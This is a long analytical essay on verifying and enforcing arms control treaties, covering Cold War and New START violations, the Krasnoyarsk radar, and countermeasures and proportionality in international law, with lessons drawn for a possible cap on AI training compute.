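Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side recognises it. Response time is how long the other side then takes to decide what to do and to build or deploy whatever is needed to cancel the advantage. Suppose B needs 36 months to turn a secret programme into a usable missile force. If A notices after 12 months and needs 18 to respond, the total is 30 months and A can respond in time. If A still notices after 12 months but needs 30 to respond, the total is 42 months and A is too late.

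Milburn and Watman calculated the detection term. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing it at every stage except research. Even if the chance at each of the other four stages were only one in two, the chance of missing the weapon at all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The process took at least ten years, which left plenty of time to react.

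That figure is probably too optimistic. It is based on the four stages being independent, but a government that can hide a factory is likely to be good at hiding a test site too. A state that secretly makes more of a weapon it already has can also skip development and most testing. That leaves only production and deployment to observe, and the same one-in-two assumption gives a 25% chance of missing both.

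Nitze relied more on the right-hand side of the inequality. He accepted that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but argued that these would be far from a usable force, because the Soviets could not flight-test them, train crews or maintain bases without a serious risk of discovery. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported his testimony that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant force only at great cost, "with steadily decreasing reliability". The treaty's ban on testing therefore helped make its ban on possession verifiable, because it lengthened the time a cheat would need to build a usable force.

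Response time gets less attention than it deserves. The strategist Fred Iklé made this complaint in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", and the problem still troubled Paula DeSutter, a former State Department assistant secretary for verification, in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter 2010). She gave Iran as the perfect example of how hard it can be to respond once cheating is detected. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, because it lacked either the weapons or the political will. If they were right, response time was infinite, and better satellites could not have made the treaties effective.

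### Fifty hidden missiles

The SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned, was mobile and carried three warheads. If the Soviets had hidden 50 of them, those missiles would have carried 150 warheads, equal to about 0.65% of the roughly 23,000 in the American arsenal at the time. By that comparison, it is hard to see what the Soviet Union could have done with the hidden missiles that it could not have done without them, especially since it could aim its long-range missiles at the same European targets.

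Other comparisons are less reassuring. Nitze expected NATO to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty, and 150 is nearly 4% of that. The Soviets had declared about 650 SS-20s, so 50 more would mean they had secretly kept one for every thirteen they declared. A West German living near a NATO airbase also had little reason to measure the danger against warheads stored in the United States. The SS-20s had alarmed NATO because they threatened Europe in particular, and Nitze himself said they had greatly increased the nuclear threat to America's allies.

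Critics call the threshold political because, although the arithmetic is correct, someone has to choose what to divide by and how small a fraction to ignore. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, cited classified estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than they had declared. If all of those were SS-20s, they would carry 900 warheads, about 4% of the American arsenal but more than a fifth of NATO's planned stock in Europe. Nitze's definition does not set the number, between 50 and 300, at which a hidden force becomes significant. Nitze replied to Helms that the Soviet figures were broadly within the range of American estimates. The Soviet Union went on to destroy 654 SS-20s, which is consistent with its declaration but does not prove that it had no others.

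Senators later asked how many covert missiles would be militarily significant under START, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to give a number. The Chiefs judged that the likely ways of cheating would have minimal military significance, and answered that Moscow had little military incentive to cheat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) records that the committee would have preferred the Chiefs to specify the types and levels of significant cheating, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. That order seems right, because officials who set the threshold after seeing the evidence can set it to suit themselves.

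The same committee admitted that the gaps in American monitoring would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The same number of hidden missiles could therefore be significant in 1982 and trivial in 1992. This is reasonable, since the danger of a weapon depends partly on who holds it, but it means that no technical study can set the threshold permanently.

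### Cheating under New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia that has since collapsed, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. In July 2010 the State Department sent Congress a report on how well the United States could verify it. In an unclassified section obtained by The Washington Times (2010), the department wrote that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on America's assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and that the United States could quickly load many extra warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Because the United States could respond so quickly, the inequality could hold even if detection was fairly slow.

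At a Senate hearing that month, John McCain asked General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, whether he agreed with the department, and Chilton said he did. McCain then asked, if cheating had no consequences, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton conceded that cheating would have an effect but said the United States would detect any significant amount. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, also testified that even large-scale cheating would not affect American submarines at sea or bombers on alert, but added that this did not make cheating acceptable.

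McCain had found an oddity in the test. The safer a country's own forces are, the less any violation matters, so a country with safe enough forces can call a treaty effectively verifiable with hardly any verification. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld came close to this position in 2002, when he defended a treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions by arguing that neither side had an interest in evading it. But McCain's conclusion does not follow, because a treaty that can survive cheating may still be worth having for the information it provides and the arms race it discourages. The State Department's argument was also specific to a country with thousands of spare warheads and hidden submarines. DeSutter argued that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, particularly without strong missile defences, and at low enough numbers she would clearly be right.

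### Condition Seven

Condition Seven of the Senate's 1992 resolution approving START gave the President 180 days to report on five agreements with the Soviet Union: the SALT I Interim Agreement, SALT II, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the INF Treaty and START. The report had to list the violations and probable violations, list the acts of compliance, and compare the military significance of the two. Hafemeister, one of two majority staff members handling arms control for the Foreign Relations Committee, recalled that the staff wanted a serious analysis because one side of the debate, led by Helms, believed that the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale.

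The report came out in March 1993, with 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the net assessment. It listed six violations of the INF Treaty. For example, the Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty required missiles and launchers to travel separately. They had also left two missiles at a base after they should have removed them, and for ten days in March 1990 had refused to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister considered none of the six militarily significant and attributed most of them to sloppiness.

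A seventh case, which the administration called a probable violation, was more serious. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States shared with West Germany.

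Under the treaty, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States had removed 856 warheads. The 72 undeclared missiles were equal to about 4% of the number destroyed, a comparison the report did not make. Its net assessment of the treaty was a single sentence, which said that on balance the treaty's achievements "have strengthened western security". The executive branch had also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the report's title.

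Hafemeister called the report poor scholarship. He wanted estimates of what the missiles on both sides of the comparison could have done to their targets, and noted that the Senate's own START report had modelled which forces would survive an attack with and without violations. He is not a neutral critic, since he worked for the committee that set the assignment, and a missile count could not support his further claim that the INF Treaty was necessary to end the Cold War peacefully. But he is right that the administration did not make the comparison of military significance that the Senate required.

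### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most thoroughly argued violation of the period was a radar station in Siberia. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against ballistic missiles, on the theory that neither side would need to keep adding missiles if neither could shoot them down. It allowed each party two defended sites, later reduced to one, and prohibited a defence of the whole national territory. It also regulated large radars, which take years to build and would be the slowest part of a secret national defence to complete. A party could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. Radars placed this way could detect an incoming attack but could not track missiles over the interior or guide interceptors towards them.

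In the early 1980s the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border and facing across Siberia. Podvig and Woolf write that the Soviets chose the site for convenience, which apparently mattered more to them than the treaty. The Soviet government claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

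American officials raised the matter in 1983 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum the two countries used for compliance questions, and published the charge in 1984. The timing suited them because President Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile defence that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and a Soviet violation helped to answer its critics. The Soviets responded with complaints about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think these complaints had some technical merit, but they never had much political effect.

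In 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the site. They concluded that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, which Soviet representatives later conceded in the commission. But the visitors also largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. Podvig and Woolf argue that even a suitable radar there could not have contributed meaningfully to the defence of Soviet territory, so the United States had no military advantage to cancel. By contrast, *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, listed Soviet missile-tracking radars among militarily significant violations.

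The legal case was much easier. The radar rule protected the ban on a national defence, which was the treaty's main purpose, so it would count as an essential provision on almost any view. After a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States announced that it would have to consider declaring the radar a material breach.

The United States never made the declaration. It kept the treaty in force and rejected Soviet offers to freeze construction or adapt the radar to another use. American officials also reportedly warned that they would struggle to conclude START, or to get it through the Senate, while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted START, and in September 1989 he wrote to President George H. W. Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar.

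Podvig and Woolf credit the outcome to a clear rule, facts on which both sides broadly agreed, and a shared wish to continue with arms control. The lack of urgency also helped. Six years passed between the first complaint and Gorbachev's letter, which would have been far too slow if the radar had really been the start of a working missile defence.

### How the legal and military tests combine

Krasnoyarsk shows that a violation can be serious in law and minor in military terms. Combining the two tests gives four possibilities.

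| | Militarily significant | Not militarily significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential provision** | A secret force of several hundred SS-20s (hypothetical) | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
| **Provision not essential** | Mobile missiles sent out before a crisis without a required notice (hypothetical) | Soviet missiles moved on their launchers under the INF Treaty |

In the top row, the injured state can invoke Article 60, and how fast it must act depends on the violation's military significance. A secret SS-20 force would require an immediate response, while the United States had time to negotiate over Krasnoyarsk. Cases in the bottom right belong in a consultative commission, where the two sides settled the dispute about moving missiles.

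The bottom-left case is awkward because the violation is militarily significant but not a material breach. Dispersing missiles without the required notice might matter a great deal in a crisis, but if the notice requirement is a minor procedural rule, violating it is not a material breach. The threatened state would have to rely on other responses, such as raising its own alert level or leaving the treaty under a withdrawal clause. Such cases should be rare, because negotiators tend to address what they fear most in a treaty's central provisions, and because a supporting duty can also be essential to the treaty's purpose, which makes violating it a material breach.

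Even a militarily significant violation may go unanswered. START prohibited the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf observe that this could count as a militarily significant violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to pursue it, and the matter never became a formal complaint. The two governments agreed that paint on the launcher and a red box on the missile's container would distinguish the new type from the old one.

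These cases suggest that the American test is a guide to policy. Before ratification, officials use it to judge whether a treaty is verifiable, and after a violation it helps them decide how urgently to respond. The Congressional Research Service stresses that a finding of verifiability does not settle whether the United States can or would respond to a particular violation. The test also does not create a legal right. The Vienna Convention does not mention military significance, and a state that stopped performing a treaty on that ground alone would itself be in breach. A lack of military significance does not remove a right that Article 60 gives, as the later argument over Russia's INF missile confirmed.

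Military significance can matter legally if the treaty's text makes it relevant. The ABM and INF treaties both allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". A militarily significant violation would be an obvious example, but the right to withdraw would come from the clause.

### Small violations and the politics of the threshold

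The standard objection to the test is that small violations accumulate. If American officials would overlook 50 hidden SS-20s, the Soviets could hide another 50 the next year. Seven batches would make 350 missiles, more than half of the declared force, though no single batch would have crossed the threshold. Ignoring small violations is also legally risky because of Article 45's rule on acquiescence.

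Baker replied that officials should watch for patterns and judge a series of small violations together. That answers the objection in principle, but to see a pattern the United States has to detect the individual violations, which takes much finer monitoring than Nitze's definition requires. Baker also didn't say how many marginal violations make a pattern.

Writing for SIPRI, Krass argued that verification deters large secret violations well but does not stop states from testing the limits or exploiting vague wording, and he doubted that it could do much about small violations. He still defended military significance as the only workable standard, because a system that treated every violation as equally important would collapse under the disputes it created. The Senate Intelligence Committee warned that states may violate treaties for reasons that have little to do with rational military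 planning. The choice of Krasnoyarsk for its convenience is an example. The sensible practice is probably to protest every violation and save stronger responses for the serious ones. Podvig and Woolf note that the standard never meant ignoring minor violations, since both governments would have sought explanations for those too.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher makes a deeper criticism in her history of nuclear verification. As Daley (2026) summarises it in *Proving the Negative*, instruments can establish what a government is able to detect, but only politics can settle how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and therefore what level of verification is adequate. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections.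 Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty that the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

Opponents of a test ban also used technical uncertainty to raise the standard. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity, but how far a cheat could exploit this depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat. Krass reports that the idea emerged in 1959–60 as part of an effort to show that nobody could verify an underground ban, and that influential figures at the American weapons laboratories, which had an interest in continued testing, encouraged such work. He also points out that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations judged Soviet compliance with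 SALT to be excellent, and that the Reagan administration emphatically rejected SALT on the same evidence.

Gallagher's argument does not make the threshold arbitrary, because measurements rule out some positions. Adelman's is one of them, since no monitoring system can be certain to find every hidden missile in a country the size of the Soviet Union. But better instruments may not settle the dispute among the remaining positions. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute cap, where opponents could present every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

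## Countermeasures and proportionality

A protest preserves a state's legal position but puts little pressure on the violator. Termination under Article 60 exerts more pressure, but it also ends the rules that the injured state wanted the violator to obey. A countermeasure is an intermediate response in which the injured state withholds something it owes the violator until the violator complies.

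Withholding would normally be unlawful, but Article 22 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001) excuses it if the state meets the conditions for countermeasures, which are mainly in Articles 49 to 53. The *Draft articles* are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary law, as they do on proportionality. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body treated the proportionality rule as custom in 2002 and noted that the United States had accepted it too.

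### The conditions for a countermeasure

Suppose A has now proved that B's undeclared building holds a large cluster of AI chips, which the treaty required B to declare. The treaty also lets each side inspect the other's declared sites. A wants to close its own sites to B's inspectors until B declares the building.

A can take this countermeasure only because B has already broken an obligation. The breach need not be material, but it must have happened, because a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken belief is itself in breach. A must also direct the measure at B. If closing the sites breaks a promise that A made to C, B's breach does not excuse A toward C. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) distinguishes this from side effects. If A suspends a trade agreement with B and a company in C loses its best customer, C cannot complain unless A had promised C that the trade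 would continue.

Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to stop the breach and make good the harm, notify B of its decision, and offer to negotiate. A can do all this at once, and it need not repeat a formal complaint it has already made. In an urgent case A may skip the notice and the offer. The Commission had in mind a state that would empty its accounts in A's banks on hearing that a freeze was coming. A compute treaty could raise the same problem if B's laboratories rented chips in A's territory, because B might copy a half-trained model out before the notice period ended.

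The measure must aim to bring B back into compliance, not to punish it. Compliance includes repairing the harm, so A can continue the measure after B shuts the cluster down if B still refuses reparation. Article 49 also requires A to choose, as far as possible, a measure that lets it resume performance later. Closing sites to inspectors meets this condition because A can reopen them. However, A cannot undo the effect of withholding notice of an activity once the activity is over. The Commission accepted that some countermeasures will have permanent effects, but a state that can choose between several effective measures should choose a reversible one.

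Article 50 lists obligations that countermeasures may not affect. A may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights, break humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals, or breach any other peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot depart even by treaty. A must respect the inviolability of B's diplomats, because the Commission thought countermeasures would otherwise turn them into "resident hostages". A must also keep using any procedure the two states have for settling the dispute.

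A must end the countermeasure once B has stopped the breach and made reparation. If B has stopped the breach but not yet made reparation, A must still suspend the countermeasure if the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make decisions binding on both states, unless B obstructs the proceedings. The reason is that a tribunal can normally order interim protection, which makes self-help unnecessary.

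### How this differs from Article 60

| | Countermeasure | Response under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach required | Any | Material |
| Effect on the treaty | It stays in force | The state suspends or terminates it, wholly or partly |
| What the state may withhold | Obligations it owes the violator under any treaty or under custom, apart from the protected ones | Obligations under the broken treaty |
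| Limit on severity | Must be commensurate with the injury | No express limit |
| When it ends | When the violator has complied | When the parties resume the treaty, or never if the state terminates it |

Because the treaty stays in force, B is still bound by all its obligations, and each further day of concealment is a breach. This is useful in arms control, where the complying state usually wants to keep the other side's limits in place. It fits Hollis's explanation of why the United States spoke only of a "violation" of the INF Treaty in 2014.

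Article 60 is more useful than countermeasures when a treaty has many parties. Suppose A, B, C and D have all promised one another to observe the cap, and B carries out an oversized training run. If A responds with an oversized run of its own, the law of countermeasures may excuse A towards B, but not towards C and D. Article 60 can excuse A towards C and D through its rule on breaches that radically change every party's position. To take a countermeasure, A would have to withhold something it owes to B alone, such as a benefit under a separate bilateral agreement.

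### Measures that do not copy the breach

Some lawyers wanted to limit injured states to "reciprocal" countermeasures, in which a state suspends the same obligation that the violator broke, or a closely related one. The Commission rejected this limit, partly for practical reasons. The injured state may have no matching obligation to suspend, or may already have performed it. For example, if A has already paid B to dismantle a cluster and B fails to do so, A can no longer withhold the payment.

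The more serious objection was moral. If a government mistreats A's citizens, A cannot mistreat that government's citizens in return, so a rule that allowed only responses in kind would leave A with no countermeasure. The Commission wrote that such a rule would reward outrages to which the injured state "was not prepared (and should not be permitted) to descend". A state that fears dangerous training runs has the same reason not to respond to one with its own.

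A countermeasure in the same field as the breach is easier to defend. While the United States was allegedly breaking the North American trade agreement, Mexico taxed soft drinks, which hurt American-owned makers of corn syrup. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal held that the tax was disproportionate. The International Law Commission's *Article 51. Proportionality* summarises the award as finding that Mexico could have pursued its aim by other measures that did not impair the protection it owed to investors. A state that suspends an unrelated obligation has to explain why it chose that one, and the people it hurts may have rights of their own.

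### Measuring proportionality

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the breach was and the rights in question. The Commission first drafted the rule to require only that a countermeasure not be "out of proportion", but changed the wording because a negative test might give states too much latitude.

Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, even if only a stronger one would make the violator comply. Suppose B would admit inspectors only if A cut off half of B's trade. The cut might still be unlawful, because it would far exceed the harm from one undeclared building. In self-defence, proportionality depends on what defence requires, so an opponent's stubbornness can justify a stronger response. Stubbornness alone doesn't justify a stronger countermeasure,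 although a breach that continues may cause more injury and so justify one.

The leading early authority, the Naulilaa arbitration, arose from a badly interpreted conversation. In October 1914 Germany was at war, but Portugal was still neutral. Schultze-Jena, an official from German South West Africa, now Namibia, crossed into Portuguese Angola with about twenty men to arrange food imports and a postal route. His interpreter barely knew Portuguese. On 19 October Schultze-Jena rode to the fort at Naulilaa, expecting to meet a Portuguese captain, who was some 50 kilometres away. When a lieutenant told him to travel on to the captain, he refused and mounted his horse, and the lieutenant grabbed the bridle. According to every witness except the interpreter, Schultze-Jena then levelled his carbine, and the lieutenant ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died, and the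 Portuguese interned two other men.

The German governor ordered reprisals. His troops destroyed the fort at Cuangar on 31 October and several border posts in November, and took Naulilaa itself in a battle on 18 December. Portugal claimed damages, and three arbitrators, Alois de Meuron, Robert Guex and Robert Fazy, ruled on the claim on 31 July 1928. A German law journal printed the award as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929).

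The arbitrators rejected Germany's defence on three grounds. They found that the deaths were an accident caused by a misunderstanding, so there was no unlawful act to answer. Germany had also made no demand. The governor had only radioed news of the "murder" to his own posts, and Germany argued that this amounted to a message to the Portuguese because it was uncoded. Finally, the arbitrators counted six acts of reprisal for one incident and found them obviously disproportionate.

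Writers at the time disagreed about whether the law required proportionality. The arbitrators did not need to settle this, because they held that reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" were unlawful on any view. Their award therefore sets only a high upper limit on reprisals. The award concerned armed reprisals, which the UN Charter has since prohibited, but the three tests the arbitrators applied survive in the Commission's articles.

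The 1978 Air Service arbitration arose from a much less violent dispute. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris via London, moving passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France said its 1946 aviation agreement with the United States did not allow this "change of gauge" in a third country. On 3 May 1978 French police surrounded a Pan Am 727 at Orly airport, and its captain had to fly back to London with the passengers still aboard.

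The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration. On 9 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the French airlines to file their schedules. On 31 May it ordered a halt to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles, to begin on 12 July and last as long as France kept Pan Am out. The halt never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July and the board withdrew its orders.

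By two votes to one, the award, published by the United Nations as *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), upheld Pan Am's right to change aircraft. In an advisory answer, all three arbitrators agreed that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. France had complained that Air France stood to lose far more than Pan Am. The tribunal replied that comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the French ban raised a question of principle that affected American aviation agreements with many other countries. It concluded that the American measures did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate".

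The tribunal admitted that its judgment was very approximate and that neither side had supplied the evidence for a better one. Paul Reuter, the French-appointed arbitrator, accepted the method but thought one could still have "serious doubts" about the result. His doubts seem fair. Almost any government can say that a principle is at stake, and a powerful one with many treaties can say it most convincingly. But if tribunals made no allowance for principle, a state could break a rule and face only a slight response whenever the immediate loss was small. A compute cap would raise the same difficulty. One undeclared cluster may do A no measurable harm, yet still injure A by leaving it unable to trust B's declarations.

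France had also argued that the United States should have waited while the two sides negotiated. The tribunal found no rule requiring this. It held that states keep the right to take countermeasures until a tribunal can protect them. However, it advised "great moderation" and called a countermeasure "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". The Commission used this award as the basis for its rules on notice and negotiation.

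Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, a step known as Variant C, after Hungary abandoned its share of the work on their joint project. Slovakia, which inherited the case, mainly argued that Variant C was lawful, but added that it could otherwise be justified as a countermeasure. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had committed a prior wrong and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. The Court rejected the countermeasure argument because the diversion was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken between 80% and 90% of the Danube's water along that stretch, which deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of a common river and had continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz wetlands. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible.

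The Court gave less attention to the other side of the comparison, which included the large sums Czechoslovakia had already spent on works that were useless without water. In his dissent in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, Judge Vereshchetin (1997) argued that the diversion was a lawful countermeasure, and that it did not matter whether Czechoslovakia had thought of it as one, since a tribunal has to decide that question objectively. He was right on the second point, and the majority did examine the plea. On proportionality the majority has the better argument, because Czechoslovakia lost money and a power supply through Hungary's breach, while Variant C took most of a river that belonged to both countries.

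The three awards use different tests. The Commission took the word "commensurate" from the last, and that standard is stricter than the tests in Naulilaa and Air Service, though it gives no formula. A tribunal weighs the kind of right each side has at stake as well as the size of the loss.

### States that suffer no injury of their own

Article 49 lets an "injured" state take countermeasures, and Article 42 defines the term narrowly. A state is injured if the violator owed the obligation to it individually. If the obligation was owed to a group, a member is injured when the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other members. Under Article 48, other states with a legal interest in the rule may demand that the violator stop and make reparation. The Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures.

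Governments have sometimes restricted trade or flights in response to human rights abuses in another country. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over genocide. In 1986 it suspended South African Airways' landing rights, contrary to an aviation agreement, to press for an end to apartheid. European governments banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 over the crisis in Kosovo. Britain first planned to give the twelve months' notice that its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required, but then announced that President Milosevic's government had forfeited its right to notice because of his human rights record.

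The International Law Commission concluded in 2001 that countermeasures by states not directly injured by a breach were sparse in practice and came from a small group of states. In other cases governments had suspended treaties on a different ground, a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 54 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility therefore says only that the articles do not prejudice the right of states not directly injured to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid taking a side. Practice has grown since then. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, and many lawyers defend this as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. Others doubt that the right exists, or point out that powerful states would be the ones to use it.

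Parties to a compute cap might avoid the uncertainty over whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. If one state's secret training run undermines every other party's reason for holding back, the breach radically changes the position of all of them, so each is injured in its own right. The uncertainty would mainly affect states outside the treaty and breaches of minor duties that harm no particular state.

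### Reagan and the end of SALT II restraint

American presidents used the language of proportionality before the Commission finished its articles, but did not always mean the same thing by it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 never entered into force because the Senate did not approve it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan nevertheless said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His administration later accused the Soviets of encoding missile-test data that the treaty required them to leave readable, and of testing the SS-25 as a second new type of long-range missile when the treaty allowed only one. Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernised version of an old missile.

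In June 1985 Reagan decided to retire an old submarine to stay within the treaty's limits, but he also asked the Pentagon to propose "proportionate responses" to Soviet violations. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. The United States exceeded one of those limits that November, when its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles entered service and brought its total of multiple-warhead missiles and such bombers to 1,321, one above the ceiling.

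Reagan's decision to stop observing SALT II was probably retorsion. The treaty was not in force, the United States had made clear that it would not ratify it, and even if ratified it would have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan was ending a political commitment, and he did not need a Soviet breach to do so. The United States was also free to build most of the other responses that officials discussed, such as a new small missile and better cruise missiles.

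If the limits had been binding, exceeding them would have been difficult to defend as a countermeasure, because Reagan had not said that the United States would return to them if the Soviets complied. He had discarded the limits as a standard, which is closer to termination. The excess itself was hardly disproportionate, since it was one bomber and Reagan promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union.

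### New START

The Biden administration relied on the law of countermeasures much more explicitly in its dispute with Russia over New START. Besides limiting warheads, the treaty capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers and provided for up to 18 inspections a year and a constant exchange of data.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia temporarily withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching America. American officials replied that nothing prevented the Russian inspectors from travelling. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for such disputes, shortly before it was due to start in Cairo.

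On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to convene the commission within the required 45 days. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The department judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, but could not confirm that it had stayed there all year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the department's statement that the lack of inspections threatened America's ability to verify the warhead limit.

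President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending New START. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so Russia needed a ground in general treaty law, and its foreign ministry offered two. It alleged a material breach, because the United States had stopped counting about a hundred submarine launch tubes, bombers and other launchers after converting them in a way that Russia said it could not verify. It also alleged a fundamental change of circumstances, caused by American hostility and support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's central limits and to keep notifying the United States of missile launches.

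The complaint about conversions concerned the numerical limits, which are essential on any reading of Article 60. But Russia had been making that complaint since 2018, and under Article 45 it probably lost the right to invoke the breach when it agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. The second ground was weaker. The International Court of Justice had rejected a similar plea from Hungary in 1997, holding that only exceptional changes could justify it, and the war in Ukraine did not make it harder for Russia to count its warheads. Russia also suspended the treaty within days of announcing its decision, although the Convention, to which it is a party, normally requires three months' notice.

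In *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the State Department called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" and concluded that Russia was still bound by the treaty and in breach of it. In March 2023, after Russia declined to supply its half of the twice-yearly data exchange, Washington withheld the American half. From 1 June it also stopped sending daily notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, stopped sharing telemetry (the data missiles transmit during test flights), and refused to host inspections. *U.S. retaliates over Russia's suspension of New START Treaty* (Coote, 2023) reported that Washington also suspended Russian inspectors' visas.

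The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that the United States still observed the central limits and gave notice of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements. The Association also reported that the United States kept publishing its total numbers of warheads and launchers, though without the detail of the old exchanges.

These measures fit the Commission's rules well. The United States had complained formally in January, and Russia refused to change course when the two sides met the week before the June measures. Each measure withheld something that Russia was already withholding, so proportionality was easy to show. Officials called the measures reversible. This was true of the visas and inspections but less true of the daily notifications, since a report of a missile's location has little value a year later. However, Article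 49 requires reversibility only as far as possible. Coote described the measures as "punitive". They would have been unlawful if their purpose had been to punish, but the offer to reverse them suggests that it was not.

The United States would also have had a defence if it was wrong that Russia's suspension of the treaty was invalid. A valid suspension would have released both parties from performing the treaty towards each other, so Washington would have owed Moscow no data. If the suspension was invalid, withholding the data was a countermeasure. The suspension's validity mattered more for Russia, because it determined whether Russia was violating the treaty or had lawfully suspended it.

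The countermeasures did not restore inspections. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for parts of the year, but it saw no large-scale breach. Without inspections the department could hardly be more exact, because satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

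New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no binding agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The American countermeasures ended with the treaty, because the United States no longer had any obligations to Russia under it to suspend.

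## How certain a state must be before it responds

To apply the tests of material breach, military significance and proportionality, a state must know the nature and size of the violation. A state that suspects cheating usually has only an estimate of how likely it is, and must decide whether that likelihood is high enough to act on. In January 2025, for example, the State Department reported that Russia "might" have exceeded the New START warhead limit.

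### Acting at one's own risk

An honest mistake does not excuse a state that takes countermeasures. Such a state acts "at its own risk", according to the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, part of its 2001 commentary.

The International Law Commission rejected a reading of the Air Service award under which a state's sincere belief in a breach justifies a response. That reading relies on the arbitrators' statement that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards other states. France had broken the aviation agreement, so the tribunal never had to decide whether an unjustified American belief would have been enough.

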